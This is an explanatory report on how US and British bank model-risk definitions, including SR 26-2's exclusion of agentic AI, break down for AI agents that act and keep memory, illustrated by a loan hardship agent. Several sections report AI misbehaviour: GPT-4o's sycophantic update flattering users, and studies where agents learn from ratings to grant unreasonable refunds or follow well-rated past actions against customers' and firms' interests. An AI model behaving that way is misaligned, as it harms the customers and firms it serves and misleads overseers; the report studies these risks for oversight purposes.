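# How Regulatory Definitions of a Model Break Down for AI Systems That Act and Learn

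## What a definition of a model does, and what an AI agent is made of

Banks, insurers and makers of medical devices have relied on models for decades. A bank's model turns a borrower's income and payment history into a probability of default. An insurer's model turns a driver's age and address into a premium. Mistakes in these models can lose people money or harm their health, so regulators require firms to test them, keep records on them and, in some industries, get approval before using them. Regulators must first define what these rules cover, which may be a model, an AI system or a medical device, depending on the industry. A rule applies to a spreadsheet only if the spreadsheet meets the definition, in which case the firm must pay for validation, an expert check that the spreadsheet works as intended and that its users know its limits.

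Validators have to check harmless tools if a definition is over-inclusive, and risky systems can run unchecked if it is under-inclusive. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) compared existing definitions of AI with the requirements for a good legal definition and found them vague and highly over-inclusive, with some also under-inclusive.

Anyone applying such a rule has to answer two questions. The scope question is whether a system falls under the rule at all. The change question is whether an altered system still counts as the one that the firm checked or the regulator approved. The change question gets less attention, but it matters a great deal because a check covers only one version of a system at one time. A bank that validated its default model in January and refitted it in June needs to know whether January's validation still stands. Neither question is very hard for a scoring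 formula, because the formula sits in a file and somebody changes the file on a known date. Both are much harder for AI agents, which are systems, built around an AI model, that choose and carry out steps towards a goal.

### The hardship agent

Suppose a customer has lost her job and writes to her bank to ask for relief on a loan. The bank's hardship agent reads her message and opens her file. It sends her data to the bank's default-risk model, which returns a probability that she will stop paying. It also searches its notes for similar cases, then decides whether to grant relief. The agent can defer up to, say, three monthly payments itself by calling the bank's loan system, but anything larger goes to a human. When the case closes, the agent writes a note for use in later cases, perhaps that seasonal workers tend to resume paying in spring.

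The agent is built around a language model that runs on a vendor's computers and that the bank reaches over the internet. The bank has added a page or two of written instructions, a set of tools (the customer file, the default-risk model and the loan system), permissions such as the three-payment limit, and the store of notes. Only the default-risk model looks much like a model as United States bank guidance has traditionally defined it, roughly a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates.

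An insurer's claims agent and a clinic's prescription-renewal agent have the same parts. The claims agent reads the claim file, calls a model that estimates repair costs, pays claims up to a limit, and keeps notes. The renewal agent reads the patient's record, calls a program that scores the risk of a drug interaction, renews certain prescriptions without asking a doctor, and keeps notes.

### Five ways the agent can change

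Retraining is the most familiar change. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, and retraining changes them. In the hardship agent, the model most likely to be retrained is the default-risk model, which the bank's own analysts refit when new loan data come in. They plan the work, save the result as a new file and give it a new version number, so the bank will almost certainly know about the change. Banks will seldom retrain the language model, because the vendor holds the weights. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some of its models, which means retraining them slightly on the customer's own examples. But OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of planned retirements, gives 6 January 2027 as the date when even existing customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs.

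The vendor can update the language model on its own schedule. The bank can request a dated snapshot, which is supposed to stay the same, or an alias, which points to the newest model, and that choice determines whether an update comes with a new version number. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new models behind the alias "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026. A model can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Snapshots also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the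 retired model fail. A bank that stays on a snapshot therefore delays the vendor's update, but then has to accept a larger one by a deadline.

Some changes come with no notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which vendors serve their models) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to its possible next words. They flagged an endpoint when those probabilities moved well outside their usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year, and none on OpenAI's 19. The changes remain suspected because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no vendor confirmed a change. Two of the vendors that the researchers contacted declined to give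 details, and two did not reply.

A bank could run the same kind of monitoring cheaply, at least on some models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same group that doesn't need the probabilities. It looks for inputs where two possible next words are almost equally likely, since even a tiny change to the model will then change which word it produces. However, the customer has to set the model's randomness to the minimum. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, neither returns the probabilities nor lets customers set the randomness, so a bank that built its agent on Astra could use neither method as published.

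Even a vendor can be slow to notice that its model's answers have gotten worse. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers, although there had been no new release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation. It lasted for weeks and, according to figures that Chauvin and colleagues cite, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak.

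### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a vendor update going wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company later withdrew. GPT-4o ran in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the year since GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had shipped five major updates to it, all under the same name, according to the company's fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive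 actions.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the evaluation and trial results. It expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

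The worry is that a hardship agent running on that version would grant a deferral to a customer who pleads hard, whatever the default-risk model returned. A bank using a dated snapshot would probably not have been affected, since OpenAI made this update in ChatGPT. But OpenAI, which tests language models routinely, examined the change and approved it. A bank's validators would have had to do better while seeing much less of the model.

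### Instructions and tools

The Sunday-night edit is also an example of the third kind of change. OpenAI changed some text but not the weights, and says this removed much of the harm within hours. Such edits can also do serious harm. Altered system prompts caused three incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The bank's own staff write the hardship agent's instructions, and they can change "offer a deferral where the policy allows" to "offer a deferral wherever possible" in a few seconds. This doesn't change the model's version number, and the instructions have a version number only if the bank keeps one. The validation team may not know about the edit unless the bank requires staff to report it.

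New tools and permissions also come mostly from the bank. Raising the deferral limit from three payments to six changes none of the model's weights and perhaps one line of a settings file, yet it doubles what a bad decision can cost. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has let customers replace an agent's tool list in the middle of a session, and some of the new tools take effect the next time the agent calls the model. The bank would know about a tool it added itself but could more easily overlook a change inside an existing one. If the credit-risk department refits the default-risk model, it sees an ordinary retraining with a new version number, while the team running the hardship agent may notice only that more customers now get deferrals.

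### Memory that builds up in use

An agent's memory can change its decisions without anyone at the bank choosing to make a change. The agent writes a note after one case and retrieves it in another, which adds the note to the language model's input. The model's weights stay the same, but the decision may differ because the input does. No version number records this change, and staff would notice it only if they read the notes or tracked the agent's decisions over time.

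Engineers call a system locked if its behaviour does not change in response to what it encounters after deployment, and adaptive if it does. The United States Food and Drug Administration uses the same terms for medical devices. The hardship agent has a locked language model inside an adaptive system. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) stresses this difference. An agent that only keeps notes has the same weights in every session. Without its notes it is no more competent than on its first day, although with them it may improve substantially. Whether this counts as learning is a fair question for researchers, but it matters less to a regulator, because customers deal with the agent and its notes together.

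Notes can greatly improve an agent even when its weights never change. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 simulated banking customer-service tasks, four attempts at each, and about 700 policy documents to search. An agent that wrote itself notes after learning only whether it had succeeded reached 1.6 times the success rate of an agent without notes. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it reached 2.6 times that rate. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because later attempts repeated the same tasks. The researchers also work for the company whose memory product they tested. Notes can also help another company's model, which may matter more for the question of what counts as a change. Mistral Large's success rate rose by about 22 percentage points when it read notes written by Claude Sonnet 5. A bank could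 therefore replace its language model, carefully validate the new one, and still carry over the old agent's habits in the notes.

Agents can also learn bad habits. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran a simulated customer-service agent through 100 rounds of conversation and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when it abruptly began to behave unsafely. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and learned that refunds earn high ratings. One simulated run with ten test queries is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a larger experiment found similar behaviour. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings, and gave them to seven leading models. Models such as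 GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the historically well-rated action against the interests of the customer or the firm in more than 60% of cases. Without memory, none of the models did so. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules cut the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The hardship agent is in nearly the same position, with deferrals in place of refunds, particularly if the bank feeds customer satisfaction scores back to it.

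An agent's accuracy can depend heavily on which past cases a firm lets into its memory store. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents tend to repeat what they did in similar past cases, including their mistakes. An agent that answers questions about health records got 16.9% right with a fixed set of examples, 13.0% when it stored every case it handled, and 38.9% when it stored only those that passed a strict check against the known answers. A bank doesn't have known answers to check against, so it would need people to check the cases.

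A note that is true and harmless in itself can also alter decisions it has nothing to do with. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents professional tasks along with irrelevant memories of a user's private life, for example that he skims novels quickly. In one scenario, such a memory could lead the agent to choose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, such memories changed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings to worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke the fault, so these are worst-case figures and don't show how often it occurs in everyday use.

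### Three assumptions

The scope and change questions have clear answers only if three assumptions hold.

One assumption behind a definition of a model is that the object has a boundary. The hardship agent's language model belongs to a vendor, its default-risk model has its own validators, its loan system serves the whole bank, and its notes come from customers' cases. Drawing the boundary around the language model alone leaves out most of what determines a decision, while including everything makes each repair to the loan system a change to the agent.

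The definition also assumes that the output is an estimate that a person uses. The default-risk model fits this well. It returns a 7% chance of default, a loan officer uses the figure to make a decision, and a validator can later compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The agent's output is an altered loan. No later event shows whether granting the deferral was correct, as a default does for a prediction, so the validator has to judge the deferral against the bank's policy and the agent's authority, after the bank has already gone without the payment.

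The last assumption is that the object stays the same between checks. A bank might validate an important model once a year. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, the agent went from safe to unsafe within ten conversations, and a busy hardship agent could have that many in a morning.

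## United States bank guidance: from a broad definition to an exclusion for agents

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. Banks used the guidance, known as SR 11-7, for fifteen years to decide which systems to list as models and how to validate each one. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which defines a model more narrowly. A footnote to the new definition excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and agentic AI.

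### The definitions of 2011 and 2026

The older definition appears in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The full guidance, preserved in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, adds that a model has three components. An input component delivers data and assumptions, a processing component turns them into estimates, and a reporting component translates the estimates into useful business information. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the core of this definition but adds and drops several words.

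| Part of the definition | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "quantitative method, system, or approach" | "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" |
| What it applies | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "statistical, economic, or financial theories" |
| What it produces | "quantitative estimates" | "quantitative estimates" |
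| Components | input, processing, reporting | none listed |
| Qualitative inputs | covered if the output is quantitative | not mentioned |
| Left out | approaches without a quantitative output | simple arithmetic; rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it; generative and agentic AI |

The word "complex" and the exclusion of simple arithmetic take ordinary spreadsheets out of the guidance. In 2011 the regulators had warned that spreadsheets which staff build themselves to generate estimates are "particularly prone to model risk". The effect of dropping "mathematical" and "techniques" is less clear. Read strictly, the change could exclude many machine-learning models, which rest on technique more than theory because their developers keep whatever predicts well. The agencies probably didn't intend this, since they state in the footnote that ordinary AI models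 remain covered.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk. In 2011 it meant the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation, from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. In 2026 it means "adverse financial consequences". If the hardship agent wrongly turns away a customer who has lost her job, the 2011 definition easily covers the harm, but the 2026 definition covers it only if someone can identify a financial consequence.

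### The hardship agent, phrase by phrase

The hardship agent meets most of the 2011 definition. It is a "system" or an "approach", words broad enough to cover the language model together with its instructions, tools and notes. Its input data are the customer's message and file. The message is prose, but the definition accepted qualitative inputs. The language model came out of statistical training, so the agent applies statistical "techniques", even if nobody has a theory of why it chose a two-month deferral over a three-month one. The requirement for "quantitative estimates" is harder to meet, because the Federal Reserve accepted qualitative inputs only if the output was quantitative, and the agent produces an altered loan, a reply to the customer and a note for its own later use.

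One can argue that the agent meets this condition too. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picking one, and repeating the process. Its developers trained it to get those probabilities right on existing text, which is statistical estimation in the ordinary sense. The agent also has the three components, if turning probabilities into sentences counts as reporting. It could still count as a model even though the bank's staff never see the probabilities, just as a credit scorecard that displays only "approve" or "decline" is a model because it calculates a score to reach that result.

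However, the bank relies on what the agent writes and does, not on its token probabilities. The scorecard's hidden number estimates whether the applicant will repay, while the language model's hidden numbers estimate which token comes next, which doesn't interest the bank. A validator also couldn't check those estimates, because a letter that nobody has written yet has no true next word. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return its probabilities, so a bank using it couldn't even see them.

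The reply seems stronger, since so much of the 2011 guidance depends on comparing estimates with later outcomes. But it doesn't cover every agent. Suppose a developer instructs the language model to rate the severity of each customer's hardship from 1 to 10, or to estimate how many months the customer will need to find work. The bank is then using a quantitative estimate about the customer, so the agent contains a model even on the narrower reading. The developer can add or delete that step with one sentence of instructions, so under the 2011 definition one edit could move an agent into or out of the guidance.

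Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that decided its agent was not a model was still expected to control it. The regulators wrote in a footnote that more qualitative approaches outside the definition should also have "a rigorous control process". The new footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes the agent whatever its output. British regulators use a wider definition of a model than their US counterparts, and Canada's definition explicitly includes AI.

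### Trying to validate an agent

If the bank treats the agent as a model anyway, validation under both texts consists of checking its conceptual soundness, analysing its outcomes, and monitoring it in use.

To check conceptual soundness, a validator reviews how the developers built the model: which data and variables they chose, what they assumed, and what their tests showed. For the default-risk model, the validator can ask the analysts who fitted it. For the language model, a vendor holds the evidence and will probably not share its training data. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 text, a bank can measure how interpretable a model is or compare it with other models where a review of the theory is impractical. But the agencies still describe it as sound practice to understand a vendor model's design and development data, and a bank that rents a frontier language model can do this only superficially.

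The validator can do more with the parts that the bank wrote itself, because the instructions, the tools, the three-payment limit and the rules for keeping notes are all open to review. The validator can also use sensitivity analysis, which the regulators recommended in 2011. This means changing an input slightly and checking that the output stays within an expected range, since large swings suggest an unstable model. For the hardship agent, the validator could rewrite a customer's message with the same facts and more distress, or add an irrelevant note to the agent's memory, and check whether the deferral changes. Dabas and colleagues ran much the same test with irrelevant memories, and the agents did badly.

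Outcomes analysis fits the agent worst. It compares a model's outputs with what happened, which takes only simple arithmetic for the default-risk model. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 7% chance of default, about 70 should default. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 8, so if defaults are independent, 95% of such groups should have between roughly 54 and 86 defaults. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so a careful validator would use a wider range. If 110 borrowers default, the model needs attention.

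Suppose the agent grants 1,000 deferrals and 150 of those customers default within a year. Nobody can tell from this figure whether the agent did well. Without relief, 300 of the customers might have defaulted, or the same 150 might have, in which case the bank only waited longer for its money. A deferral is meant to change the outcome, so the outcome alone can't show whether the decision was right. The bank could find out by granting relief at random in borderline cases, but it would then be refusing some people help by chance, which few banks would want to explain to a customer or a court.

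The 2011 guidance contains weaker comparisons that a bank could adapt. When developers adjusted a model, the regulators wanted the bank to run the old and new versions in parallel and test both against real results. A bank could run two versions of the agent on last month's cases, with the loan system disconnected, and ask experienced staff to judge the cases where the versions disagree. The FDIC's version of the guidance explicitly allows expert judgment as part of outcomes analysis.

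The regulators' 2011 advice on overrides, a subject the 2026 text does not mention, suits agents well. An override happens when a model's user ignores, alters or reverses its output. The regulators wanted banks to analyse the reasons for overrides and track their results, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs work. The hardship agent is a user of the default-risk model, and it overrides the model whenever it grants relief despite a default-risk estimate that weighs against it. A log of those cases would show the bank where the agent's decisions depart from the model's estimates, and perhaps which to trust.

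Monitoring carries over to agents best, because the agent acts through the bank's own systems and the bank can record everything it does. The 2011 guidance also called for strict control of a model's code, so that only approved parties could alter it and the bank had a log of every change. If the bank treats the agent's instructions, tool list and permissions as code, this rule catches most changes by the bank's own staff, but not a vendor's unannounced update. The agent's notes break the rule because the agent continually edits them itself. Both texts also direct monitoring at changes in products, exposures, activities, clients and market conditions. These changes occur outside the model, and the regulators evidently assumed that the model itself would stay the same until somebody adjusted it.

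Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year and validate any "material changes", a phrase the regulators left undefined. It presumably covers a vendor's new language model but not the four-hundredth note in an agent's memory store. Yet in the simulation by Shao and colleagues, an agent became unsafe through this kind of gradual accumulation. The 2026 text omits both the annual review and the sentence on material changes. The timing of validation now depends on, among other things, the "frequency and scope of model changes", which in practice leaves each bank to decide when a change calls for validation.

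### Footnote 3

In footnote 3 of the 2026 guidance, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies call these systems "models" and don't suggest that they fall outside the definition or carry little risk. The exclusion would hardly have been necessary if the agencies had thought that the words "quantitative estimates" already kept language models out. Novelty is a temporary reason, but the footnote has no expiry date and no condition for bringing the systems back in.

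In the third sentence, the agencies write that each bank should draw on the way it already manages risk to decide how to govern and control a tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover. This is softer than the 2011 footnote, under which banks needed a rigorous process for their qualitative approaches. Banks now need appropriate governance and controls, and they decide what is appropriate.

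The last sentence keeps traditional statistical and quantitative models in scope, along with "non-generative, non-agentic AI models", so a neural network that predicts defaults still counts as a model. The guidance defines neither "generative" nor "agentic". The missing definition of "generative" will seldom cause trouble, but "agentic" could mean any software that acts without a person's approval, only software that plans its own steps, or only systems built on a language model.

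The exclusion also depends on a system's technology rather than its use. If the bank replaced its default-risk model with a language model that reads the customer's file and returns a 7% chance of default, the loan officer would use the answer in the same way, and a validator could test it against actual defaults with the same arithmetic. Yet the new model would fall outside the guidance that covered the old one, even though the bank would have less insight into how it works.

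### Three systems near the boundary

The guidance excludes the hardship agent but covers the default-risk model that the agent calls. According to the Federal Reserve's 2026 text, even a sound model can carry high risk if it is misapplied, and a bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis. If the analysts built the model to help loan officers approve new loans, using it in an agent that decides on hardship relief is a new application. The model's validator can therefore reasonably ask how the agent uses the 7% figure, and whether it treats the figure as covering a year rather than a month. It is less clear whether the validator can ask about parts of the agent that don't involve the default-risk model, such as its notes on seasonal workers.

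A thorough check of each model would still miss some failures. Cognitive World's *Agentic AI Fails in the Layer SR 26-2 Left to You* gives the hypothetical case of an agent that moves cash between parts of a bank. The treasury department treats funds as available once nobody else has a claim on them. The risk department adds a daily limit, the ledger's definition depends on when payments settle, and the reporting team applies its own eligibility test. The agent merges these four definitions of available funds into one and transfers the money. Each definition is correct within its own department, so a validator who examined the four systems separately would find nothing wrong.

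Suppose the bank replaces the language model with a script that defers one payment whenever the default-risk model returns less than 10% and the customer has never missed a payment. The bank can classify this script without deciding whether it is "agentic". The 2026 definition excludes deterministic rule-based software unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies its design or use. If a manager picked 10% because it is a round number, the script is excluded. If an analyst derived the figure from loss data, a theory underlies the script and this exclusion no longer applies, but the script is probably still not a model because it produces an action rather than an estimate.

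The hardest case is a fraud model that retrains itself. It scores each card payment for the probability of fraud, blocks the card when the score passes a threshold, and refits itself every night on newly confirmed frauds. It produces a quantitative estimate by statistical means and generates no text. But it acts without human approval, so it is out of scope on the broadest reading of "agentic" and in scope if the term requires a system to plan its own steps, since it takes the same step every time. The narrower reading is more plausible because the agencies justified the exclusion on the grounds of novelty, and automatic card blocks are not new. Even so, a bank that would prefer not to validate the model can find some support in the text.

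If the fraud model is in scope, the guidance fits it only in part. Outcomes analysis works fairly well, because cardholders report frauds the model missed and complain about payments it wrongly blocked. However, the model goes through about 365 versions a year. A validation team cannot examine every version, so it would have to validate the nightly procedure that produces them and set limits on how far the results may drift.

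### What an exclusion from voluntary guidance changes

The 2026 guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and the agencies promise that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC's version of the old guidance set its general threshold at $1 billion. A large bank that ignores the guidance for its default-risk model therefore faces no formal penalty, just like a bank whose agent falls outside the guidance.

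The exclusion still has practical effects, partly because banks have learned to treat guidance as more than advice. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Examiners expected banks to follow it. If they treat SR 26-2 the same way, a bank will know what they expect for a default-risk model but will have to guess what they expect for an agent.

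The definition also affects who reviews a system inside a bank. A system on the model inventory usually gets an independent validator, documentation and a date for its next review, while other systems may get little more than a security check. Before April 2026, a validator who wanted to examine the hardship agent could argue that it fell under SR 11-7 or at least needed a rigorous control process. Now the team that wants to launch the agent can cite a footnote from three federal agencies to argue that it is excluded.

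The law still applies to excluded systems. In the first footnote of the guidance, the agencies reserve the right to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Four months later, on 27 August 2026, two of the agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, made this power harder to use by issuing a final rule that defines "unsafe or unsound practice" and revises how examiners criticise banks (OCC, 2026). The new standards steer examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

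Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) explains that examiners at the two agencies can also no longer make supervisory recommendations, and that the agencies must base their determinations on "objective facts and sound reasoning". This matters for agents because the early warning signs tend to be process problems. A bank that keeps no record of edits to its agent's instructions, or never reads the agent's notes, may not have lost any money yet. Examiners could previously have recommended that the bank fix such problems. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to scrap the new limits because of risks from AI.

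### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for examiners reviewing how banks use "Super Intelligence", or SI. The name is misleading, since superintelligence ordinarily means AI far more capable than people. The OCC took the term from Executive Order 14434 and applies it to everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies". The quoted phrase adds no systems that a bank could list in an inventory, so in practice SI means AI and includes ordinary card-fraud models.

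The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems because, as the OCC points out, the April guidance still covers the rest. Its sixteen components range from data governance to internal audit. Unlike the April guidance, it doesn't require an examiner to know whether an agent is a model. The risk class may depend instead on the potential consequences of a failure, the "transfer of agency" (in effect, how much of the decision the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The rule-based deferral script falls outside the April guidance regardless of its complexity, but it gets attention under this framework because it can alter a loan.

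Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors, including whether a decision is reversible, how it affects customers, and how wide the system's permissions are. On these criteria, the hardship agent would probably rank well above a drafting assistant, because it acts alone up to its limit and the bank can't easily withdraw a deferral after telling the customer. Raising that limit would move the agent further up the ranking.

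The framework also covers change in more detail than the April guidance. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may record, before deployment and again after a "material change", what an agent is for, who may invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a human has to review or suspend it. The bank may reassess the risk at the same times. A new tool or permission clearly changes this record, so the bank should notice it. An edited instruction changes the record only if it affects the agent's purpose or actions, so replacing "where the policy allows" with "wherever possible" could go unnoticed. For models that vendors update continuously, the framework suggests that banks adapt the scope and frequency of their checks.

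Memory is again a difficult case. As part of data governance, a bank may consider the new data that a system creates through its outputs, logs and feedback, which surely includes an agent's notes. But no single note is likely to look like a material change. Monitoring may detect the notes' combined effect if the bank sets its thresholds according to the agent's expected rate of change, as the framework also suggests.

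A bank can decline to do any of this. The framework uses "may" and "could" throughout, even in what the OCC presents as its overarching principle, that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of failure. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess their own systems with it. Morrison Foerster nevertheless tells its clients that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider. A cautious bank will presumably read it as a list of likely examination questions.

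The OCC provides a technical lexicon in an appendix. The lexicon can't settle the boundary cases above, because it supplements the OCC's manual for its own examiners, whereas footnote 3 belongs to guidance that three agencies issued together. The two documents also differ on agents. The three agencies excluded them from the principles of model risk management in April, but the OCC suggested in November that some of the same principles "may be instructive" for them.

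### Examiners' questions and the missing request for information

Before going further, the agencies planned to ask the public for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April that this joint request would follow "in the near future", but by early December 2026 the agencies had apparently not published it. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) records that in September the agencies did request comments on a related subject, how banks deal with outside suppliers. These could include the vendor of the hardship agent's language model.

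Meanwhile, examiners have had to ask about AI without agreed standards. By June they had begun to do so in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. The American Banker article predicts that banks will be asked how they monitor and test generative and agentic AI, and what their "effective challenge" is. That term, which comes from SR 11-7 and remains in SR 26-2, means critical analysis by independent experts with enough influence to get a system changed. So even if examiners never mention the guidance, they may well apply one of its main ideas to agents it excludes.

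State regulators have been more specific. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. The federal guidance, SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and few banks are that large, so the state playbook may well reach more institutions.

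### Was the carve-out a good idea?

The main argument for the exclusion is that the technology moves too fast for rules. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) writes that regulators have signalled that this makes definitive guidance impractical, though he adds that banks must still face the risks. The argument has some merit. OpenAI's mid-session tool changes, for example, arrived six months after the agencies finished their text. A detailed validation procedure from April would not have covered them, and banks might have followed it anyway because examiners would check for it. Guidance can also stay in place for a long time, as SR 11-7 did for fifteen years.

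The old guidance also did some harm. The American Banker article criticizes the agencies but concedes that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. A validator who demands a back-test of a system that makes no forecasts wastes time, and may approve an elaborate document that has little to do with whether the agent is safe.

Defenders of the carve-out can add that it leaves other controls in place. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Banks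 have established ways to vet vendors, restrict access to payment systems and limit what a junior employee may approve. The hardship agent's three-payment limit is a control of this kind, and a bank can apply it without deciding what counts as a model.

The critics mainly complain that the riskiest systems now get the least guidance. The guidance fully explains how to validate a default-risk model that advises a loan officer, but it mentions agents that alter loans by themselves in only one sentence of a footnote. The American Banker article supports removing a framework that does not fit, but says failing to replace it is "where the risk lives". State attorneys general have taken the argument to Congress. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that the attorneys general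 want Congress to do the opposite.

The speed of AI development is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests for particular kinds of AI, but it is a much weaker reason to prescribe nothing, because some sensible expectations hardly depend on the technology. A bank should know which actions an agent can take, keep a record of them, cap the losses it can cause, and review the agent when its permissions change. SR 11-7 lasted as long as it did partly because so much of it was this general. The OCC wrote down several such expectations in November, less than seven months after it had joined in calling agents too novel to cover, even though the technology had not slowed down in between.

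How much harm the exclusion does depends on how banks use the freedom it gives them, and there is little public evidence on that yet. A large bank with an experienced validation team will probably keep testing its agents, because it would bear the losses. The bigger worry is a bank where the team that builds an agent also decides which controls are appropriate for it. Footnote 3 allows this, and under the August rule OCC and FDIC examiners may find it hard to object until they can identify a material financial risk.

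## British financial regulators: general principles, applied by firms

British regulators expect firms using AI agents to follow the same general principles that cover every other technology. They have neither excluded agents from their rules nor written new rules for them. In this approach, called principles-based deferral, a regulator states general aims and leaves each firm to decide how to meet them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers.

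### A definition that accepts words as output

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. Its definition of a model matches the 2011 American one, except that it accepts qualitative output as well as the quantitative estimates the US regulators required.

Several banks noticed this during the consultation and asked the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) what it intended. The PRA replied in *PS6/23* (2023) that it wanted the definition to cover recommendation systems in client services and other AI with qualitative output, such as software that suggests further products to customers. It added that several other regulators had broadened their definitions in the same way since 2011.

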